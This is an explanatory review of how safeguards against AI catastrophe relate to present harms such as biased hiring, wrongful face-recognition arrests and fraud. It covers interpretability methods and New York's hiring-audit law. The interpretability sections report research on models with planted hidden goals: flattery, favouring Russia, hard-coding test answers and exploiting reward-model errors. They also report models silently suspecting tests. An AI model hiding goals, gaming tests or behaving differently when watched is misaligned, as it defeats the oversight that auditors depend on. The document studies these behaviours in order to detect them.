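# Where safeguards against AI catastrophe help or hinder the reduction of present AI harms

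## Two kinds of AI harm and how one safeguard can affect both

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms some people through wrong decisions, lost privacy and new tools for criminals. Many researchers and some governments fear that more capable systems could cause harm on a far larger scale. Safeguards, which some writers call mitigations, are the technical measures, company practices and laws that aim to reduce either kind of harm. A safeguard designed against one kind can also reduce or increase the other.

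### Catastrophic risk and present harm

Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or comparable damage to society. A common example is a chatbot helping someone with little training make a biological weapon, by explaining how to grow and spread a pathogen and guiding them through steps that would otherwise be too hard. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out this kind of help to novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. It is hard to judge how much the help would matter, since an attacker must also obtain materials and make them work.

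Another example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The same review concluded in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities for this but were getting better at working on their own. Models were also distinguishing tests from real use more often, which weakens the tests that developers run before release.

Present harm is harm that AI already causes to identifiable people or groups. In 2024 a face recognition match led to the arrest and jailing of Alain Vizcay Osorio in a Kentucky check fraud case. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective go ahead. The detective denies wrongdoing. CBS News' *Florida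 man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) describes a woman whom US Marshals arrested at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children.

Other present harms are less visible to the people who suffer them. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cites a deployed health algorithm that referred too few Black patients. A patient whom such a system fails to refer may never find out.

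The two kinds of harm differ in size and in the evidence they leave. A police force that changes its rules on face matches can count false arrests before and after. Nobody can count the epidemics that a chatbot's filter prevented, so researchers use indirect measures, such as how many dangerous test requests get past the filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence as solid for harms from AI-generated media and for software vulnerabilities, but dependent on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for many future risks.

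Large-scale fraud falls between the two kinds of harm. Scammers use AI to make fake profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and videos of a victim's relatives, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) explains. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) treats that sum as a minimum, and an estimate from the Consumer Federation of America, in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The total is enormous, and the average reported loss of about $40,000 is a disaster for a household, but losses on this scale are far from a collapse of society.

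A California law of 2025, SB 53, shows where a legislature drew the line. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and the model has to be doing one of these things:

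- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The fraud of 2025 falls short of this test because the losses came from thousands of separate swindles, generally run by people. But the Act counts theft by false pretense as theft, so a scam that a frontier model ran unsupervised would legally be a catastrophe if it took more than $1 billion in one incident. The Act's definitions do not cover the phrase "one incident", so an automated campaign against 100,000 pensioners could count as one incident or 100,000. Hacking can also be either kind of harm. An AI-assisted break-in that exposes one clinic's patient records is a present harm, while an attack that shuts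 hospitals across a country could be catastrophic, even if both depend on the same skill at finding software flaws. It therefore makes more sense to classify the event than the technique.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Two research communities have formed around these harms, but the division is coarse. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the communities as overlapping, and *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes many competing voices in the wider public debate.

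AI safety centres on severe risks from capable systems. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces this concern to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of machines coming to dominate people. The modern field starts with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligent machines as a threat to human survival. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such fears into technical problems, including reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing human extinction as a moral priority. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) shows that much of the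 field's growth took place outside universities, through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as papers. The field's evidence comes mostly from models. Silva sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,182 on AI safety. Of these, 94% relied on automated metrics, 38% examined what goes on inside a model, 21% designed attacks on one and about 1% studied people.

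AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability and harm in systems already in use. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it grew out of older research on technology and society and gained momentum when such systems began to cause visible, documented harm. Early landmarks were studies of discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search. The field has its own conferences, such as the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. In Silva's count of 4,226 ethics papers, 42% dealt mainly with fairness and discrimination and 23% with privacy and surveillance. Ethics researchers also use automated metrics, in 69% of papers, but about a tenth of their papers draw on data from participants and about one in twenty on an audit or a deployed system. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers often attribute failures to a badly specified goal, while ethics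 researchers attribute them to a social and technical system that reproduces old inequalities. The ethics researchers' approach is useful in Osorio's case. According to his complaint, police policy already treated a match as only a lead, so a more accurate algorithm would have fixed only part of what went wrong.

Silva's figures should be read with care. The sharpest contrast is that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers. But Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so much of that gap follows from the definition. A language model also sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts. And conference papers poorly represent a community that built its own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. Silva found only 28 papers on scheming, control,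 dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined, probably more because such work appears elsewhere than because little of it exists. The difference in types of evidence seems more reliable, and it affects how safeguards are evaluated. Each community tends to test a safeguard in the way it knows best, and the two seldom write papers together.

### What "AI safety" should mean

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the word "safety" should cover both kinds of harm. On their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. They mainly argue against the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field wholly or mostly to catastrophic harm from future systems. They observe that many researchers profess the broad definition but work by the narrow one. They also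 reject a view of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because it would exclude philosophical work and much work on governance.

They ask which definition would be best, regardless of current usage. They judge a definition by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether adopting it would lead to less harm.

On the first test, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and that questions such as how well a model withstands attack are not specific to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. A definition of safety that covers the instructions but not the hate speech therefore separates two harms with the same cause.

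For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities. In one, people rank projects by how much harm of any kind each is likely to prevent, and governments choose their experts the same way. In another, only future catastrophe counts, so work on present harm is ranked lower before anyone has looked at its merits, and the people who understand it lose their place in policy discussions. Researchers who run experiments on today's models would also have to argue that the results will apply to future ones, and those already convinced of the catastrophic view are the most likely to do so. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as gatekeeping, and add that companies could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

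One worry is that a broad field would neglect catastrophic risk. They reply that catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority, and that if work on it prevents more harm than the alternatives, it will still come first. They suspect it won't, but they don't argue this in detail.

The second test is easier to pass than it looks, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the broad community ranks projects by the harm they prevent. A real community that calls itself broad might rank projects badly or take on too many. They also don't explain how a funder should weigh a small chance of a million deaths against a thousand certain cases of discrimination. Their point about shared causes is stronger, but it applies only to harms that do share causes, and research on what chatbots learn from their training text would not have kept Osorio out of jail.

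The narrow meaning already has consequences in law. SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risk "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns", according to the law firm Goodwin's note *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer could carry out every duty in the Act while its model marked down job applicants by race. Companies' own safety frameworks are similarly narrow. Most contain no threshold for discrimination that would oblige the company to act, according to Silva, who names Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves concerns such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to other assessments, although the 2025 edition covered them.

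A narrow scope does no damage if something else covers the rest. Osorio, for example, is relying on constitutional protection against unreasonable arrest, which is far older than any AI law. The danger is that a legislature or company may address "AI safety" in the narrow sense and believe it has addressed AI harm as a whole.

### Four relations between a safeguard and the two kinds of harm

An imaginary chatbot company records everything its users ask, along with their names, and employs ten people to search the records for signs of danger.

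Synergy means that one safeguard measurably reduces both catastrophic risk and a present harm. Suppose a user breaks a question about growing a pathogen into forty innocent-looking pieces and asks them over three weeks. A filter that checks each message separately lets them all through, but the company can see the pattern in its usage log. In the same log, it finds that another account has written 900 letters in the name of one bank. Closing both accounts could help prevent both weapons and fraud, but the log has produced a synergy only if tests confirm that fewer such users now succeed.

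The log also holds other users' questions about their illnesses, marriages and immigration papers, which a thief who broke into the company could now steal. The safeguard against one kind of harm therefore increases the risk of the other. Conversely, a privacy rule that forced the company to delete the log every night would protect those users but erase the three-week pattern.

Now suppose an employer builds a hiring tool on the company's model, and the tool gives women lower scores. Each log entry looks ordinary, with a CV going in and a number coming out. The staff are looking for weapons and scams, and the bias appears only when someone compares the scores of many applicants. The log has a coverage gap, meaning that it guards against one kind of harm and leaves the other untouched, though it may appear to cover both. The company can truthfully advertise that it monitors for harmful use,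 which may falsely reassure job applicants.

Competition for resources arises when work on one kind of harm takes money, staff or attention that the other would have received. If all ten employees read alerts about weapons, messages from users who talk of suicide wait in a queue. This competition depends on the budget, not on how the log works, so hiring ten more employees might end it. It is hard to prove because someone has to show what the staff would otherwise have done. People who say that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm are claiming that this competition occurs across a whole society.

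A safeguard can have all four relations to present harms at once, because each relation depends on which harm is considered. The log helps against fraud, damages privacy and does nothing about biased hiring. Calling it "good for both kinds of harm" would be misleading about every present harm here except fraud.

### Three questions to ask of any safeguard

To find out which relations hold for a real safeguard, one has to ask:

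1. What does it do mechanically? The log stores text and lets staff search it. That explains why it can expose a pattern across weeks, and why it has no bearing on a model that people download and run on their own computers.
2. What did anyone measure, for each kind of harm? A count of closed accounts shows that the staff were busy. It does not show that fraud fell, because the swindlers may have moved to another chatbot. For weapons the best available figure may be the share of planted test users whom the staff catch, which is weaker evidence than a fall in actual harm but better than none. A result for one kind of harm is no evidence about the other.
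3. Who pays? The company pays wages and storage costs and may pass them on in its prices. Users pay in privacy, whether or not they ever did anything suspicious. A toxicologist whose ordinary questions set off an alert may lose access to the chatbot in the middle of a project, and a small competitor may be unable to afford ten reviewers at all.

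## Interpretability: correcting biased hiring decisions and finding hidden goals

A company that searches its logs for weapons and scams can miss a hiring tool that gives women lower scores, because each log entry looks ordinary. Interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by examining the numbers it computes internally, offers another way to find the bias. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. AI safety researchers study activations partly because they hope to catch models with hidden goals, which could be an early stage of losing control of them. In 2025 two researchers applied the same kind of method to biased hiring, and it worked well. Interpretability is therefore a promising way to reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe, provided that its success with hiring is evidence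 of how well it can find hidden goals.

### Bias that appears with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, borrowed a design that economists use to test human employers. They gave a model each of 111 IT workers' résumés several times, changing only the name and pronouns so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or a white candidate, and from a man or a woman. Each time, the model decided whether to offer an interview. If it accepts 60 of 100 résumés under Black names and 50 of the same 100 under white names, the gap is 10 percentage points, and only the names or chance can explain it.

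Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences and prohibited both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest set out principles of equal opportunity over several paragraphs. In a bare prompt, these instructions kept the gaps near zero, as earlier studies had also found.

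Then the researchers added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the culture from the company's careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with only yes or no. These gaps vanished when the models had to reason first, and came back when they also had to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps reached 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but deleting them made little difference.

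Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning. The same was true of Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where changing the name and pronoun reversed the decision. One of these résumés described about 20 years of IT work, much of it in the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model judged the skills transferable and offered an interview. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, it counted the military background and the lack of experience at a modern tech company against him and rejected him. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so a recruiter who read only one would have no reason to object.

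This matters for catastrophic risk too, since many safety researchers hope to notice a dangerous plan by reading a model's reasoning. But the two cases may differ, because, as Karvonen and Marks point out, a model can judge a résumé without working through any steps and then produce a justification. Its reasoning may reveal more on a task that it can solve only step by step.

Later work suggests that models mention race and gender more often than it first appeared. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same set of résumés, and on loan and university applications. The models often did cite race or gender when these affected a decision, although the count includes remarks that race was "not a factor". But each model had at least one hiring gap of roughly 3 to 5 points that it mentioned in no more than 30% of the decisions that flipped.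 *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which compared 18 models on anonymised résumés with subtle social and cultural markers, reports that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias overall, though it reduced bias in some models.

The bias also depends on the model's age. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of Black and white candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points, more than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had measured at 108 large American companies. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.0 points in favour of Black names. On gender, the largest gap was 5.8 points in favour of women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to make models behave well first overshot and then improved.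 If so, the bias against white and male candidates is a side effect of an earlier safeguard. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is encouraging but limited, because the prompts gave little information about the employer beyond its name, the job title and the place. The models of 2025 also looked fair at first, but no longer did when a careers page was added to the prompt.

### Correcting the activations

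An instruction to ignore race is only one piece of text among many in a prompt, and other text can apparently undo its effect. Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the activations themselves, with a technique called affine concept editing. They worked out the correction on simple, artificial decision scenarios from an earlier study and then applied it to the real résumés. For race, the steps at each layer are:

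1. Feed the model many texts about people from one group and average the activations. Do the same for the other group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that describes how activations tend to differ between the groups. Divide each number by the amount it normally varies, so that a few erratic ones do not dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. Call it u.
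3. Find the position of each group's average along u. For any activation v, this position is ⟨v,u⟩, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The point halfway between the two averages is b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation v with v − (⟨v,u⟩ − b)u.

Suppose the averages lie at 3 and −1. The midpoint is then b = (3 − 1)/2 = 1. A candidate at 2.6 is 1.6 above the midpoint, so the formula subtracts 1.6 times u, and the candidate ends up at 1. A candidate at −0.5 moves up by 1.5 and also ends up at 1. Since everyone now has the same position along u, that position cannot affect who gets an interview. The formula leaves the parts of the activation at right angles to u unchanged. Ideally, these parts include relevant qualifications, such as a candidate's ten years of network administration.

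Zero is not necessarily neutral, although moving everyone there would be simpler. In the example, zero is much closer to the group at −1 than to the group at 3, so all candidates would come to resemble the first group. In practice, zeroing left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The midpoint correction reduced the gaps in all four open models that Karvonen and Marks tried, typically to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked on résumés without names, where the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or at a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. This is the most impressive part of the result, because the original direction was derived from names. It also suggests that employers who delete names may be wrong to assume that the résumés are anonymous.

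General ability fell slightly. The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the share of candidates it accepted when the prompts contained realistic details.

| Model | MMLU, before and after | Candidates accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
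| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by raising one half of the candidates to the acceptance rate of the other half lifts the overall rate by 6 points. Two gaps of that size, one for race and one for gender, would account for 12 points, but the rate rose by 13.5. The correction seems to have made this model more lenient as well as fairer. The experiment didn't measure who would do the job well, so it is unknown whether the additional candidates deserved interviews.

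The researchers also did not compare their correction with fine-tuning, which would train the model further on examples of fair decisions. Fine-tuning might work as well or better, though it would probably need realistic prompts, because the models were already fair on the simple scenarios. The experiments covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real screening uses.

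The correction has no obvious downside for applicants, and an employer that runs an open model can install it cheaply. But it requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet has to rely on the developer to apply it.

Other researchers have tried to locate bias more narrowly, in individual neurons, the small units that make up a layer. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) gave small models pairs of sentences that differed in one attribute, such as an old or a young neighbour knocking on a door. They ranked the neurons by how strongly each neuron's response changed, then switched off those at the top. Llama-3.2-1B kept on average 99.5% of its scores on general tests when they switched off 5 or 20 of its 131,072 neurons of this kind.

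Switching off neurons had an erratic effect on bias. One measure of religious stereotyping fell from 5.3% to 3.7% with five neurons switched off, but rose to 6.7% with forty. In another run, switching off five neurons changed a police officer's line from a threat to shoot a Black man into a demand to search him, but also made a Latino family's neighbours start to hate them. Martra and colleagues blame the way they ranked neurons, which used the size of each neuron's response but not its sign, so they selected some neurons that pushed towards a stereotype and some that pushed against it. Affine editing keeps the sign and has a definite target, which is probably why it is more predictable, although the models and tests were also different.

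An internal difference can also exist without any visible bias. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed a direction for expertise from sentences by self-described experts and novices. In a version of the same hiring task, positions along this direction varied with the race and gender that a candidate's name suggested, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The direction could still influence decisions, since shifting Gemma-2-2B's activations one way along it raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to 25%. An audit of selection rates, such as New York City requires for hiring software, would not flag this model, and arguably should not, since nobody has lost an interview. But a different prompt might turn the internal difference into a difference in hiring rates, so it makes sense to test the model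 further.

### Searching for hidden goals

An auditor looking for hidden goals has to find out what, if anything, is wrong with a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 practice models for comparing ways of doing this. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours and does not usually admit to it when asked. Some are mild, such as flattering the user or becoming increasingly excitable during a conversation. Others are closer to what safety researchers fear, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or writing flawed scoring rules that would let an AI system earn rewards without doing its task.

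The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% and was black-box, meaning it used only the model's inputs and outputs. A helper model wrote many opening passages, the audited model continued them as plain text instead of replying as a chatbot, and the agent read the results. Two other tools that generated large numbers of inputs reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

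Tools that read or changed activations did less well, and how much they helped depended on the model. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They made almost no difference on comparable models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by nearly 4 percentage points on the models that best resisted questioning.

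The agent struggled partly because it wasted good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts, picked out the input and output formats of programming contests. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. They add that more capable agents may narrow the gap, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available.

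A newer tool produces hypotheses by turning activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to work together. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If the description leaves out something important, the copy should be poor, so training rewards the first model for descriptions that lead to good copies. The score is

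1 − (average squared error of the copy) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. If the average error is 3 and the average distance from the mean is 10, the score is 0.7, which is typical of the finished tools.

This score does not require a description to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep the descriptions in ordinary English by first training both copies on summaries written by another model. They also tested whether the descriptions capture anything that affects behaviour. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the edited description, and used the difference to alter the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

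The main test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, that all came from a single motive. The model had learned about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and it did whatever those programs would wrongly prefer. An AI auditor had to identify this motive without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor provoked one of the habits, read the descriptions of the activations and found a reference to known biases of reward models.

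This is a real improvement, but an auditor that fails at least 85% of the time cannot certify that a model is safe. The researchers also had the advantage of reading activations at a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant concept. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions named particular habits but never mentioned reward models. Nobody would know which layer to choose in an unfamiliar model.

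The descriptions also contain false statements. One description of the rhyme quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean history, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Further training did not reduce the error rate. An auditor can check a quotation against the original text, but has no comparable way to check a claim about the model's motives.

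The tool is also expensive, because it writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation and the developer pays for the computing time. Covering more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript is impractical, so the developer can inspect only excerpts of a long job.

### From a known attribute to an unknown goal

Karvonen and Marks chose to study race and gender before they examined any model's internals. They therefore knew which groups to average, which pairs of résumés to compare, and which interview rates would show whether the correction had worked. An auditor looking for hidden goals starts without this knowledge, because a model might favour one country, one company's products or its own continued operation, and no list covers all the possibilities. Even a correct guess may be hard to confirm if the behaviour appears only in rare situations.

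Success with hiring is therefore weak evidence about finding hidden goals, though it is better evidence about what to do after finding one. The experiments showed that a direction computed from artificial scenarios can still work on real résumés, even with a clue as indirect as an alumni network. If auditors already suspected a particular goal and could write texts with and without it, the same arithmetic might weaken the goal, but nobody in these studies tested this.

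Sheshadri and colleagues tested a closely related method. They computed a direction from the difference between honest and dishonest responses and added it to the activations of their practice models, hoping the models would reveal more. The auditor's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to misconduct they had no tendency to commit, and the auditor wasted time on false leads. A hiring auditor would notice this kind of failure by testing the correction against interview rates, but the auditor of hidden goals had only the confessions to rely on.

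Bias auditors can also overlook attributes that matter, so the contrast between known attributes and unknown goals is not absolute. Arcuschin and colleagues built their system to find what auditors miss. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests attributes that might affect decisions. The system then adds or removes each attribute in hundreds or thousands of applications and counts how many decisions change. It found the familiar effects of race and gender, and also some that nobody had told it to look for. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish by 4 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 points more often.

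This is closer to the search for hidden goals, but still easier. The attributes are all things someone could write in an application, and the answer is always yes or no, whereas a hidden goal may be unrelated to the words of the prompt. The system also works without activations. When the problem was unknown, generating many inputs and reading the outputs worked best both in this study and with the 56 practice models. Natural language autoencoders are the main exception.

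They also offer the best prospect of serving both aims, since a tool built to find hidden goals could help reduce present harms. Researchers don't have to choose an attribute to look for in advance, and the descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the model has inferred it from context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared in the reply. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not. The tool thus helped to explain an ordinary defect in which the model guessed a person's background from thin evidence, much as a hiring model does when it infers race from a college. But this is a single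 case, and it doesn't show how often the tool would find discrimination.

Both kinds of auditor also need to know whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. In a safety test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never said so. Anthropic found such signs in less than 1% of real conversations. A bare prompt about a nameless employer may also look like a test. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that it is then hard to tell whether a model is fair or only acting fair because it suspects a test, which is another reason to test hiring tools with realistic prompts.

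Affine editing has reduced bias in simulated hiring, and natural language autoencoders have sometimes found a motive that researchers planted. Neither tool has a measured result for both kinds of harm, so the evidence does not yet show synergy. The two lines of work do share expertise, since Samuel Marks co-wrote the hiring study, the 56-model benchmark and the autoencoder paper, but papers in AI ethics still rarely use interpretability methods. Researchers could test directly whether one tool helps with both harms by planting an unusual bias in one hiring model and a hidden goal in another, then giving auditors the same tool and the same amount of time to find each.

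## Outside audits: New York's hiring law and reviews of frontier models

Employers have little reason to look for bias in the hiring tools they rely on, and AI developers have little reason to look for faults that would delay a release. An outside audit gives the job to someone with less to lose from a bad result. New York City has required such audits for some hiring tools since July 2023, under Local Law 144. More recently, frontier developers have begun to let outsiders assess their claims about catastrophic risk. The two kinds of audit developed separately, but both kinds of auditor could use interpretability tools if companies gave them access to activations. Much of what went wrong under New York's law could also go wrong in reviews of frontier models.

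### What New York requires

The law applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, a 2024 paper, calls it the most developed audit mandate for AI. It covers any such tool derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics, but only if the tool is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's final rules interpret that phrase narrowly, as summarised in *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* (Richards, Pidot and colleagues, 2023). The score has to be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion that someone reached by other means. If a recruiter gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, the law does not apply, even though the score may settle every close case.

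An employer using a covered tool needs a bias audit from within the past year, as Inside Privacy explains, and must publish the results and notify candidates. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer or vendor may still choose and pay the auditor. The published summary must give the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. The law doesn't require tests for age or disability bias.

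The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = (selection rate of a group) / (selection rate of the most selected group)

Suppose a tool passes 200 of 500 men and 140 of 500 women to the interview stage. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the impact ratio for women is 28/40 = 0.70. American regulators have long used a four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied and may keep using the tool. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median and compares those shares in the same way.

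The same 10-point gap in acceptance rates can produce very different ratios. Rates of 60% and 50% give 0.83, which satisfies the rule of thumb, while rates of 15% and 5% give 0.33. Ratios are also unstable for small groups. If the most selected group has a rate of 40% and another group has only ten applicants, choosing three of them gives a ratio of 0.75 and choosing four gives 1.00, so selecting one more person can change whether the tool looks biased. The city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some meaningless ratios but could also omit a group of 99 people from a pool of 5,000.

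The ratio also can't separate bias from differences between applicants. Karvonen and Marks avoided this problem by using matched résumés, but an audit of real applicants compares people whose qualifications may differ. A low ratio could reflect a difference in experience, and a ratio near 1 could hide bias against a group whose applicants were stronger. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but the law doesn't require anyone to do so.

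*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors largely free to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data and the coverage of demographic groups among the difficulties they met. They work for an auditing firm that built software for complying with the law, so they have an interest in more auditing, but also direct experience of the problems.

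### Few published audits and little checking

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites another count, by Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

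The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some presumably used no such tool, and others may have used one in a way that the narrow definition exempts. Outsiders can't distinguish these employers from those that should have published an audit and didn't, which is why Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance". Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they have a reason to decide that it doesn't, because a published ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected candidate who sues for discrimination.

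The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The city might not have been able to prove these, but if even half were genuine, the department had missed most of the violations.

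The department had received only two complaints in two years. This is weak evidence of how often employers broke the law, because rejected candidates cannot see their own scores or anyone else's. Complaining was also hard. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and only three reached the right place. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and more checks that do not depend on complaints.

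The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost an employer more than half a million dollars if the city imposed the fines. But large fines deter few people if inspectors rarely notice violations. None of these studies measured whether hiring in New York became fairer, so the law's effect on the present harm it addresses is unknown.

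### What METR could see at Anthropic

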